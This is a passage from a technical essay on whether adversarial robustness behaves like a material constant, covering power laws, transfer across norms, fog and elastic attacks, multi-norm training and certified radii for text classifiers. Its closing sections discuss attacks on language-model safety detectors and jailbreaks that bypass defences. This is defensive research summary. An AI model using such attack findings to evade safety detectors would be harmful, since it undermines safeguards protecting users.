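Some results suggest that distances follow a common law after all. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much accuracy networks lose when an attack may change each pixel by up to ε. For small ε the loss followed a power law,

loss = A · ε^B,

with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for the usual attacks. They found this for large ImageNet networks, for thousands of randomly chosen MNIST architectures and for a linear classifier. It even held for a network that had memorised MNIST digits with shuffled labels, where B was 1.2.

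The estimate m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖ is accurate for small distances and explains this. Some images are almost ties between two classes, and training doesn't prevent margins from being arbitrarily close to zero. If margins near zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, doubling ε doubles the number of images that flip, which gives B = 1.

This resembles ASTM's treatment of brittle steels, where the whole class shares one exponent and tests determine only K_0. Here, A would be the number measured for each network. But A depends on the data, because it depends on how many images are near-ties, and it describes only tiny changes. On ImageNet, the law held for ε below about 0.2 brightness levels out of 255, a fortieth of the usual 8/255. Performance in that range also doesn't predict performance at larger ε. At 0.2 levels, NASNet-A, an ordinarily trained network, lost less accuracy than two adversarially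 trained networks, although adversarial training helped greatly against larger changes.

The exact distances that Bosman and colleagues later published give the law mixed support. One of their MNIST networks lost 7 per cent of its correctly classified training images at ε = 0.012 and 34 per cent at 0.04, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.3. Another lost 51 per cent of its 99 images at 0.04 but none at 0.012, where it should have lost about 11 per cent if the exponent were 1.3. The law may still hold below 0.012, but 99 images are too few to tell. The law also conflicts with the log-normal distribution, under which distances near zero become rare much faster than under any power law.

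In 2021 Giacomo De Palma, Bobak Kiani and Seth Lloyd proved that in very wide networks with random weights, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is of the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the input dimension. Their experiments with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported this scaling.

Other trained networks fit the law less well. For inputs with 3,072 numbers, 1/√d is 0.018. Fawzi and colleagues measured a distance of 0.014 of the picture's length for the SVHN network, which is close, but 0.00020 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about ninety times less than 1/√d. The law leaves out a constant factor, but no single constant can fit both networks, because their inputs are the same size. In the example by Gao and colleagues, fitting the data reduces the distance to about the input's length divided by d, well below the distance for random networks.

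### What would correspond to temperature

Toughness also depends on temperature, but temperature is a single number. An engineer can measure it before a part goes into service and read the toughness off a curve made from tests at several temperatures.

For networks, the closest thing to such a curve is the saturation experiment, in which robust accuracy rises steadily from 33.0 to 79.4 per cent as p increases. The experiment covers one dataset, one kind of alteration and one training method. To extend the curve to new images, an evaluator would need a measurable property of the images to plot on the horizontal axis, and the two that Ding and colleagues tried did not work. Without such a property, a table of distances has to name the dataset as well as the network and the norm, and an evaluator has to measure the distances again for new images.

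## Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of perturbation

The fourth condition for a material constant was a formula for applying the measured value to other shapes and loads. For a network, a different load corresponds to a different threat model, such as larger changes, changes limited in a different norm, or artificial fog added to the picture. Robustness carries over in the engineer's sense if a known rule converts the value measured under one threat model into the value under another, without new attacks on the network.

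Most researchers test whether a defence built against one attack also helps against others, rather than whether robustness measured under one attack predicts robustness under another. Whether a defence helps against other attacks matters to whoever deploys the network. But if an evaluator has to run the second attack to find out how well the network resists it, the first measurement hasn't predicted that result.

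If threat model S allows every change that threat model T allows, a network's robust accuracy under T is always at least its robust accuracy under S. This lower bound can be far below the actual value, as it was in the conversion between norms.

### Across sizes and norms

The broadest comparison of norms is in *Adversarial Frontiers* by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026). They measured distances in the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms for 30 adversarially trained networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per network. For each image they kept the smallest distance found by any of seven minimum-norm attacks. A selection algorithm divided a budget of up to 12,000 passes through the network among the attacks, always adding the attack or extra run that improved the result most per pass. They tuned the selection on 17 of the networks, and it worked about equally well on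 the other 13.

They also ran AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time. Its results for two of the CIFAR-10 networks are as follows.

| Training | Robust accuracy, l-infinity, 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, l2, 0.5 (%) | Robust accuracy, l1, 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against l-infinity changes | 66.5 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
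| Against l1 changes | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

The first network leads the second by 31 points in the l-infinity norm and trails it by 43 in the l1 norm. An evaluator who had only the l2 column would call them nearly equal, and the gap is even smaller when the attacks are pooled, at 62.7 against 62.2.

Knowing which norm a network was trained against isn't enough to infer its robustness under one norm from its robustness under another. Two of the ImageNet networks, both trained against l-infinity changes, have robust accuracies of 45.2 and 46.0 per cent at an l-infinity size of 4/255. Their accuracies are 8.6 and 36.0 per cent at an l1 size of 40, and 6.5 and 27.5 per cent at an l2 size of 3.0.

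A result may not carry over even to another perturbation size in the same norm, because the robustness curves of different networks can cross. On CIFAR-10, at the usual l2 size of 0.5, one network has a robust accuracy of 71.1 per cent and another 58.9, but the second is ahead at larger sizes. When Scionis and colleagues ranked networks with AutoAttack at ten sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under l2, and all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two under l-infinity. Some of these moves are easier to dismiss than the reversal of a 12-point lead, because at very small sizes the ranking is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy, and neighbours can be only a few tenths of a point apart.

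Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index to rank networks without choosing a perturbation size. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves. These distances describe an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network for that image. The index is the area under a network's robustness curve divided by the area under the imaginary network's curve. Since each area is a mean distance, the index is also a ratio of mean distances.

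Suppose network A has distances of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images, and network B has 0.4 on both. The imaginary network takes the larger distance on each image, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a mean of 0.5, so A and B both score 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent. But an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 defeats A on one image and B on neither, while an attacker limited to 0.5 defeats A on one and B on both. The index ranks networks without an arbitrary choice of perturbation size, but it doesn't predict accuracy at any given size. It also changes when someone adds a network that has a larger distance than the imaginary one on any image.

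The index still needs a norm. The table gives its value for four CIFAR-10 networks, with each network's rank among the 20.

| Training | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against l-infinity changes | 36.0 (13th) | 25.5 (14th) | 54.2 (16th) | 87.7 (1st) |
| Against l1 changes | 63.4 (3rd) | 81.9 (1st) | 73.9 (3rd) | 43.3 (16th) |
| Against l0 changes | 72.2 (1st) | 17.3 (18th) | 19.9 (18th) | 13.5 (18th) |
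| Against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes | 64.6 (2nd) | 60.0 (3rd) | 60.4 (7th) | 45.6 (15th) |

Rankings are more consistent across norms on ImageNet. Three networks from one research group, all trained only against l-infinity changes, rank in the top four under every norm, and the same two networks always come last. The rank correlation between l1 and l-infinity, calculated from the published index values, is 0.85 for the ten ImageNet networks and almost exactly zero for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The mix of training norms on CIFAR-10 explains part of this difference but probably not all of it, since the correlation is still only 0.3 among the 12 CIFAR-10 networks with l-infinity training. There are only ten ImageNet networks, and three are closely related, so the ImageNet result may mean little more than that some networks are better built than others. Even on ImageNet, l-infinity results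 would predict the networks' order under l1 fairly well but their l1 accuracy badly.

### Elastic deformation, fog and snow

Changes that move pixels or simulate weather are measured in their own units. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and colleagues included an elastic attack, which warps the image smoothly. Its size is a limit on how far pixels may move, which can't be compared directly with a change in brightness. They therefore tested every attack over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained against the attack should do about as well on attacked images as an ordinary network does on unchanged ones. At the largest, the attack should either seriously reduce accuracy or produce images that confuse people. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the l1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

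"Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types" describes an experiment in which copies of ResNet-50 were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of five kinds of perturbation, and then tested against 32 attacks. Training against elastic perturbations of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic perturbations that large and lowered it against all the other kinds. This happened over a range of sizes, so a poor choice of size can't explain it. Training against l2 perturbations did better than training against l-infinity perturbations on every kind except l-infinity, where it did slightly worse.

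The same group then built a benchmark of six attacks that a defender isn't supposed to train on (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*). The attacks are l1, elastic, JPEG (which alters the coefficients of the compressed image), fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of stripes). The attacker optimises the fog or the snowflakes to mislead the network. To score a network against an attack, they add up its accuracy at six attack sizes and express the total as a percentage of the best total achieved by training directly against that attack. The last column averages the six scores.

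| Training | Accuracy, unchanged images (%) | Score against l-infinity | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

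The two scores rise together up to 4/255, but beyond 8/255 the unforeseen score falls while the l-infinity score is still rising or nearly flat. Networks with l-infinity scores of 59.8 and 89.1 have almost the same unforeseen score, so the l-infinity score alone does not reliably predict the unforeseen score.

Robustness to unforeseen attacks can also improve without much increase in the minimum adversarial distance. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains a network on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, without using attacks. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, but its l-infinity score only from 2.7 to 6.1.

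In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack. The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76 per cent, but no network scored above 3.30 per cent on its worst attack, where every network did worse than random guessing. The low figure is partly due to the benchmark's design, because a minimum over 180 attacks depends heavily on which extreme strengths are included. The rankings are more informative. The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked only fourth to sixth by average. Attacks that moved pixels around were the hardest to resist. Deeper networks often did worse than shallower ones on this benchmark, although earlier work had found that larger networks do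 better against single norms.

Even under a fixed norm, robustness can depend on where in the image the change is made. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, kept changes to the main object small but allowed ten times as much l2 change in the background, where people pay less attention. Their attacks were highly effective against networks that withstand conventional attacks. The background changes were much larger than any used in training those networks, so the attacks succeeded partly because robustness to small changes did not carry over to larger ones.

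### Random noise and natural corruption

For random noise there is a rule that works. If the decision boundary near an image is almost flat, noise of length r crosses it with a probability of about

Φ(−ρ√d / r),

where ρ is the l2 distance and d is the number of input values. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with noise of length 5.5, doubling ρ to 0.2 lowers this probability from 16 per cent to about 2. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite proofs that a larger l2 distance brings more robustness to random noise, both for linear classifiers and for curved boundaries if the local curvature is low. This has the form that the fourth condition asks for: a measured distance goes in, a prediction for a different kind of change comes out, and the curvature marks the range of validity.

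The evidence conflicts on whether adversarial robustness carries over to blur, bad weather and poor contrast, which aren't random noise in this sense. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares 6,466 small architectures on 15 common corruptions of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy correlates fairly strongly with accuracy on every corruption except changes in contrast. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) covers 55 ImageNet models and instead reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness for the same architecture.

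The two results are compatible if the sign of the relationship depends on whether the architecture or the training varies. A better architecture may improve both kinds of robustness under the same training method, while stronger adversarial training of the same architecture may improve one and reduce the other. An evaluator would then need to know why two networks have different perturbation distances before inferring anything about their robustness to blur or snow.

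Tests with natural-looking disturbances don't substitute for attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examined networks that detect changes between satellite images and found that optimised attacks exposed failures that simple disturbances did not. The paper adds that this comparison does not establish robustness to natural corruption.

### Training against several norms

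If robustness in one norm doesn't carry over to others, a developer can train for several. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, compare five ways to do this with l1, l2 and l-infinity changes. MAX runs an attack in each norm on every training image and trains on the most damaging one, which takes nearly three times as long as training for one norm. AVG trains on all three. MSD compares the three norms at each step of a single attack, and SAT uses a random norm for each batch of images. Their own method, E-AT, uses only l1 and l-infinity attacks, and more often uses whichever currently succeeds more.

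A small network trained only against l-infinity changes classified 6.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all three attacks. Training with MAX or E-AT instead raised this to 44.0 and 42.4 per cent respectively, but lowered accuracy against l-infinity changes alone from 48.1 per cent to 45.7 and 43.0.

Training in several norms also helps against some attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested larger networks against eight other kinds, including patches, picture frames, snow and elastic deformation. With E-AT, 15.9 per cent of images survived all eight, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best network trained in a single norm. But under adversarial fog, an ordinary network without adversarial training kept 47.3 per cent accuracy, while the five multi-norm networks kept only 33.5 to 37.2 per cent. The benefit also depends on which norms are added. Kang and colleagues found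 that adding l-infinity attacks to l2 training raised their score for unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

A developer can also convert a finished network. Croce and Hein took a large CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity changes and trained it for three more passes through the data. All figures below are robust accuracies in per cent, at the perturbation sizes used in this section's first table.

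| Further training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| Against l2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| Against l1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| E-AT | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 |

The l1 result of 70.2 per cent was 9.9 points above the previous record. The network had evidently learned something useful in every norm, although this could not be seen from its original l1 accuracy of 8.1 per cent. The original l1 accuracy also does not predict how well the conversion will go. A network of the same design with l2 training started from a much higher l1 accuracy, 34.6 per cent, and ended slightly lower, at 68.9 per cent.

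Fine-tuning resembles tempering steel in that a short treatment produces a different material, which has to be tested again. None of the five training methods comes with a rule for predicting how the network will perform under a new attack.

### Perceptual distance

If a single distance covered every kind of change, conversion would be unnecessary. In 2021, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed training networks against changes that are small in LPIPS, a measure that compares the internal activations an image-recognition network produces for two images. A slight shift of the whole picture can be small in LPIPS even though it is large in any l_p norm.

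*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained against perturbations bounded by LPIPS, a perceptual distance. The network trained with a radius of 0.5 kept 5.8 per cent accuracy when an attacker slightly shifted pixels and 38.8 per cent under l-infinity changes of 8/255. With a training radius of 1, the figures were 64.5 and 28.7 per cent. Neither network had seen these attacks in training, so the gain against pixel shifts is impressive. But the larger radius also lowered accuracy under l-infinity changes, which shouldn't happen if both kinds of robustness lie on a common scale of toughness.

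Small LPIPS changes include many of the small changes made by other kinds of attack, so accuracy under LPIPS attacks could serve as an approximate lower bound on accuracy under all of them. For the network trained at radius 1, the strongest LPIPS attack of size 0.5 reduced accuracy to 9.8 per cent, while separate attacks with l-infinity, l2, pixel-shifting and colour changes left it between 28.7 and 67.5 per cent. The bound is thus three to seven times lower than the measured accuracies, and it is not strict, because LPIPS does not completely contain the other threat models. LPIPS also depends on the network that computes it. In *MultiRobustBench*, networks with perceptual training had the two best worst-case scores, 3.30 and 3.04, but classified only about 72 per cent of unchanged images correctly.

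### A bound based on features

Dai and colleagues come closest to stating a general transfer formula. They split a network into a feature extractor h, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that acts on those numbers. For a threat model N, the variation V(h, N) is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. Suppose a developer trains against a threat model S and an attacker uses a larger one, T. Then

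loss under T − loss under S ≤ c · V(h, T),

where c combines the Lipschitz constants of the final classifier and of the loss function. The reasoning is short. The worst image in T and the worst image in S are both allowed under T, so their features differ by at most the variation, and c limits how much that difference can change the loss.

The developer doesn't know T, so can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function s, which must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor under consideration. With such a function, the developer could bound the loss under T by measuring V(h, S) alone.

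Whether s exists depends on the threat models and the networks. If S contains only the unchanged image, V(h, S) is zero for every network and gives no information about T. For linear feature extractors with a limited ratio between their strongest and weakest stretching, Dai and colleagues prove that s can be a straight line between l_p threat models. For nonlinear networks, they measured both variations at 315 points in the training of 15 ResNet-18 networks, for four pairs of l2 and l-infinity threat models. For each pair, all the measurements lay under a line of modest slope.

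However, Dai and colleagues had to measure the variation under T to draw those lines. The lines might hold for other networks of the same type, but a new kind of attack needs a new line. They also concede that the bounds can be loose and "may not be good predictors of unforeseen loss".

The bound has been more useful for guiding training. Penalising variation under l-infinity changes of 8/255 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 2.48 to 12.59 per cent against a combination of larger l-infinity changes, l2 changes, pixel shifts and colour changes. Its accuracy on unchanged images fell from 82.83 to 72.91 per cent.

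### A network with the attack size as an input

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) study perturbations of different sizes within one norm. They first confirmed that ordinary adversarial training is specialised to the perturbation size used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained at an l-infinity size of 1/255 had a robust accuracy of 86.8 per cent at that size and 20.5 per cent at 8/255, while one trained at 8/255 had 80.3 per cent at 1/255 and 43.1 per cent at 8/255. Their alternative, the Threat Conditional Network, takes both the image and the expected attack size as inputs. A small added module uses the size to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and training covers a range of sizes.

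Given the correct perturbation size as input, this one network reached 87.5 per cent at 1/255 and 45.2 per cent at 8/255, better than both specialists. It also did well at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, sizes it was not trained on. The method worked less well on TinyImageNet, where the wider version reached 21.8 per cent at 8/255, compared with 39.6 per cent for a specialist.

A defender seldom knows how large an attack will be, and Hou and Liu leave that case to future work. In their results, matching the setting to the attack size doesn't always give the highest accuracy. Against attacks of 4/255, the CIFAR-10 network was 69.8 per cent accurate when set to 8/255, but 66.4 per cent accurate when set to 4/255. Because the setting only adjusts the network, an evaluator still has to attack it at each size to learn its accuracy.

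### Is there a second parameter?

The constraint parameter Q helps to predict fracture because engineers can calculate it for a structure before it breaks. A second parameter for networks would likewise have to describe a threat model in advance, and robustness would have to vary smoothly with that parameter.

One possible predictor of whether robustness carries over to an attack is the attack's difficulty, meaning the error rate of a standard network trained directly against it. If difficulty were enough, a network would have similar accuracies under any two attacks of similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues tested this in *MultiRobustBench* by comparing pairs of attacks whose difficulty differed by at most 3 percentage points, with one attack in each pair used to train the network. They divided the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty, and the largest ratio for the network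 with the best average score was 1,901. This ratio can become very large when two difficulties are nearly equal, so its exact value means little, but it does show that attacks of almost equal difficulty can have quite different effects on the same network.

For l_p norms there is a better candidate, p itself. For a linear classifier, the distance in each norm is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights w. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖_∞‖w‖₁ and

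ρ₂ ≥ √(ρ₁ρ_∞).

For the earlier linear classifiers A and B, the rule gives the l2 distance of 0.1 exactly.

Croce and Hein reach essentially the same rule by geometry. An image that is safe from l1 changes of up to 12 and l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 is also safe from l2 changes of up to 0.22, because every such change falls within at least one of the other two limits. If the boundary is flat, everything between the two permitted regions is also safe, and the l2 radius grows to about 0.6. To test this on real networks, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with several pairs of l1 and l-infinity sizes, ρ₁ and ρ_∞, chosen to keep √(ρ₁ρ_∞) the same while the l2 radius guaranteed without assuming flatness ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The l2 robustness curves were nearly identical, as the rule for flat boundaries predicts.

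The rule uses robustness under two threat models to predict robustness under a third whose value of p lies between theirs, but it gives only a lower bound. For the large network after E-AT, at least 51 per cent of images withstood both the l1 and the l-infinity attacks, so the rule predicts an l2 accuracy of at least 51 per cent at a size of 0.5. The measured accuracy was 78 per cent. For the l-infinity-trained network in the first table, at most 9.1 per cent of images withstood both attacks, so the rule guarantees no more than that, but the measured l2 accuracy was 64.2 per cent. The rule doesn't apply to elastic warping or fog, which have no value of p.

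## Why open-ended text has no agreed radius

Every radius needs a starting input, a distance from it and a definite failure. In the formula for ρ(x), these are x, ‖e‖ and the condition F(x + e) ≠ F(x). Fog and elastic warping have no value of p, but an evaluator can still start from a particular photograph and thicken the fog until the network's answer changes. A spam filter also has all three, but a language model that answers whatever people type may have none of them.

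### Four distances between texts

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01, so the norms used to measure changes in pixel brightness don't carry over directly.

Two changes to the sentence "The drug is safe for children" can test any replacement distance. Inserting one word reverses the meaning: "The drug is not safe for children". The paraphrase "Children can take this medicine without danger" keeps the meaning but shares only the word "children" with the original. A good distance would put the paraphrase close to the original and the negation far away.

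The simplest candidate for a distance is the number of token positions at which two texts differ, which is the text version of the l0 norm. It is undefined for texts of different lengths, so it can't measure edits that add or remove tokens. Even when the lengths match, two texts at a distance of 1 can have opposite meanings, as when "not" replaces "now" in "The drug is now safe for children."

Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions, so it can compare texts of any length. Counted in words, the negation is 1 edit away and the paraphrase is 7, the largest possible distance between a six-word and a seven-word sentence. An unrelated seven-word sentence would be no further away. Any radius from 1 to 6 therefore includes the negation but excludes the paraphrase.

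An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or a whole text, so ordinary norms can measure the distance between two embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. This helps with the paraphrase, because "drug" and "medicine" end up close together. But "safe" and "dangerous" also occur in similar contexts, so they tend to be close too, and a sentence is often close to its negation because the two share nearly all their words. The distance also depends on which model computes the embedding. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) add in *AdaptDel* that certificates in embedding space typically don't cover even a single insertion or deletion.

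A semantic similarity score measures how well a change preserves meaning, as judged by people or by a model. A perfectly accurate score would handle both examples correctly, but computing it requires the judgement that a distance was supposed to replace. Tramèr and colleagues found the same obstacle for images. The right score also depends on the task. A program that sorts articles by topic should treat the drug sentence and its negation the same way, because both are about medicine.

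Even replacing a word with a synonym requires judging whether the meaning has changed. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, give the example of a review that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can flip a model's verdict from positive to negative, and a human reader might also find the second version less warm. They discard generated rewordings that a language model scores as too different from the original, and choose the cutoff separately for each task.

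### Certified radii for text classifiers

Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning, but it is well defined and can be used to state robustness guarantees for classifiers. Huang's group adapts randomised smoothing by deleting words instead of adding noise. The smoothed classifier deletes each word with probability q, classifies the rest, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

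Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability q^r, the deletions remove all r of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original text. The proof assumes that every other copy counts against the original answer A. If A had probability p_A before the attack, it therefore still has at least

p_A − (1 − q^r).

With two classes, the prediction stays A as long as this bound exceeds one half. For q = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 0.52 after six substitutions and 0.47 after seven, so the certified radius is 6. Insertions and deletions lower the bound by less in this example, so the radius holds for any mixture of six edits, even though the method itself only deletes words.

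Deleting more words increases the radius but gives the classifier less text to work with. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum deletion rate from 50 to 95 per cent on IMDB film reviews, the average radius rose from 0.34 to 4.26 edits and accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.3 per cent. Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so AdaptDel sets the rate to 1 − k/n for a text of n words, with a lower limit for short texts. With k = 23, it deletes 90 per cent of a 230-word review and 95 per cent of a 460-word review.

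The results below use a minimum rate of 90 per cent and 4,000 shortened copies per text for the certificate. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

| Task | Average length (words) | Accuracy without deletion (%) | Accuracy with AdaptDel (%) | Average certified radius (edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3 | 57.0 | 0.99 |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 2.86 |
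| News, reliable or unreliable | 270 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 5.65 |
| Email, spam or not | 228 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 6.25 |

A fixed deletion rate gave smaller radii on all four tasks, including 5.03 for spam. A version of AdaptDel with a more carefully tuned rate reached 12.35 for spam, with 96.9 per cent accuracy.

For half of the emails, the certified region contains more than 10³⁸ different texts. Nearly all of them are the original email with a few arbitrary words added, and a version rewritten from scratch would fall far outside the region. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

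A radius of three edits is reasonable for a review of 231 words, since changing three words seldom reverses the reviewer's opinion. The same radius can be too large for a short text. Wang and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions, with average radii of 3.51 for news topics (the AG News dataset), 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 1.16 for school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They test with synonyms, but their definition of the radius allows replacement by any word. Replacing "three" with "four" in a mathematics problem should change the answer. A model with a true radius of 1 on such a problem would keep its original answer and get the altered version wrong. An image classifier makes the same error when its distance exceeds ε*(x).

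Their radius also applies to text that a language model has shortened by removing the less important words. A change to the original could alter which words the model keeps. They report accuracy on unchanged text of 84.3 per cent for news and 91.0 per cent for film reviews, though for a different model, Vicuna.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses the other method of finding a lower bound, which relies on the Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how much one edit can change the scores, so a single run of the network gives the radius in a few thousandths of a second instead of a second or more. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) The paper's convolutional networks classified 65 to 75 per cent of AG News articles correctly. They were both correct and certified on 32 to 39 per cent for one edit and 12 to 14 per cent for two. An earlier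 deletion method from Huang's group certified under 5 per cent of the same articles for one edit and under 1 per cent for two, though it did better on another dataset.

On AG News, one method has an average radius of 3.51, while another certifies at most one article in seven for two edits. The two results differ in the model, the permitted changes and the text those changes apply to. A table of text radii would have to list all three, along with whether edits are counted in characters, tokens or words.

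### Language models with limited changes

Large language models can also have a radius if the question is narrow enough. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies the robustness of safety detectors, which are language models that judge whether a request is harmful. The starting input is a harmful request from a standard test set, and the failure is a verdict of "harmless". The paper smooths the detector by replacing tokens at random. If the replacement is always a blank, the guarantee is the same p_A − (1 − q^r) as for deletion. Replacing tokens with random other tokens gives a guarantee at least as strong.

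A detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. When the request was fixed and an attacker could only add a limited stretch of text, a detector built on Meta's Llama-3-8B had an average certified radius of 6.41 substitutions within that stretch.

Such a radius can't be much larger and still be meaningful. Chen and colleagues point out that adding 20 tokens is enough to make a harmful request harmless, for instance by changing it to ask only for a refusal and an explanation of the danger. A correct detector should then change its classification.

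The upper bounds are less informative. Chen and colleagues attacked three small open models with full access to the models and their defences. Defences without randomness protected at most one of 50 requests. Defences that randomised the input seemed to protect 31 to 44, but Chen and colleagues think the randomness mostly hindered the search for an attack, much as gradient masking does.

Another option is to specify how the text is changed, without setting a distance. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) altered the format of prompts at random, or added typing errors, markup and look-alike characters. These changes keep the meaning the same for a human reader, but they are much more limited than free paraphrase. In the classification tasks they used, the first token of the model's reply is the answer, so the margin is again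 a gap between scores.

A prompt gets a certificate if this margin exceeds its expected loss under random changes plus an allowance for scatter. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 10 per cent of outcomes lie more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the average. Suppose a prompt has a margin of 3, and random changes lower it by 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.7. The allowance is then 3.2 × 0.7 = 2.2, and the prompt gets no certificate because 1.5 + 2.2 = 3.7 exceeds its margin. If the certificate ignored the average loss, the threshold would be 2.2 and the prompt would pass.

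Zhou and colleagues found that random changes cause a systematic shift of this kind, which they estimate and subtract. For three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the correction raised the share of certified examples from 8–9 per cent to 17–56 per cent for format changes, and from 9–32 per cent to 14–64 per cent for the other changes. It also lowered average accuracy on unchanged prompts by 1 to 16 per cent.

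This guarantee covers typical changes, so if it allows 20 out of 200 variants of a prompt to fail, an attacker will pick one of the 20. The term "robustness radius" can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues use it for how far a model's output may drift, so in their paper a smaller radius is better.

### Attacks that leave the neighbourhood

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, sets out what a neighbourhood of similar prompts can guarantee. Choose a distance (token substitutions, edit distance or a semantic distance) and a size ε. Let R be the share of inputs for which the model makes the same decision throughout the neighbourhood, and V the probability that an attack produces an unwanted output. Then

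V ≤ 1 − R,

provided that attacks stay inside the neighbourhood and that the model never produces an unwanted output on unchanged inputs. The proof is short. If the original output was acceptable and the attacked one isn't, then the decision changed somewhere inside the neighbourhood, and this can happen for at most a share 1 − R of inputs. If unchanged inputs already give unwanted outputs with probability β, the bound becomes β + 1 − R.

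Attacks on chatbots generally leave any such neighbourhood. For them Maloyan proposes a fitted curve,

V ≈ min{1, k(1 − R + η)^α},

where η is the average probability that an attack leaves the neighbourhood. The constants k and α come from data and may differ between models and types of attack. The curve can summarise attacks that someone has already tried, but it puts no limit on new ones.

The theorem also needs a definite decision, which free text doesn't provide. Maloyan's measure for free text takes a fixed reference answer, compares, token by token, the probabilities the model assigns under the original and altered prompts, and averages the differences, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens and the altered prompt makes the model certain to write "not" at one point where it was previously certain to write something else. If nothing else changes, the average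 difference is 0.005, although the answer may now mean the opposite. Maloyan describes finding a bound on V from this measure as an open problem. The value also changes with the choice of reference answer.

### Harmful answers and the missing starting point

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that general-purpose language models pose a more fundamental problem than the choice of distance. They first explain why image researchers limit attacks. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the classifier's answer of "dog" is not a failure, because whether an answer is wrong depends on the input. The attacker therefore has to leave the picture recognisable as a cat, and researchers use a small norm as a proxy for that requirement.

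If a model should never give a harmful answer, such as an explanation of how to build a bomb, then giving one is a failure whatever the prompt was. An attacker has no original prompt to preserve, so there is no reason to choose one prompt over another as x in the formula for ρ(x).

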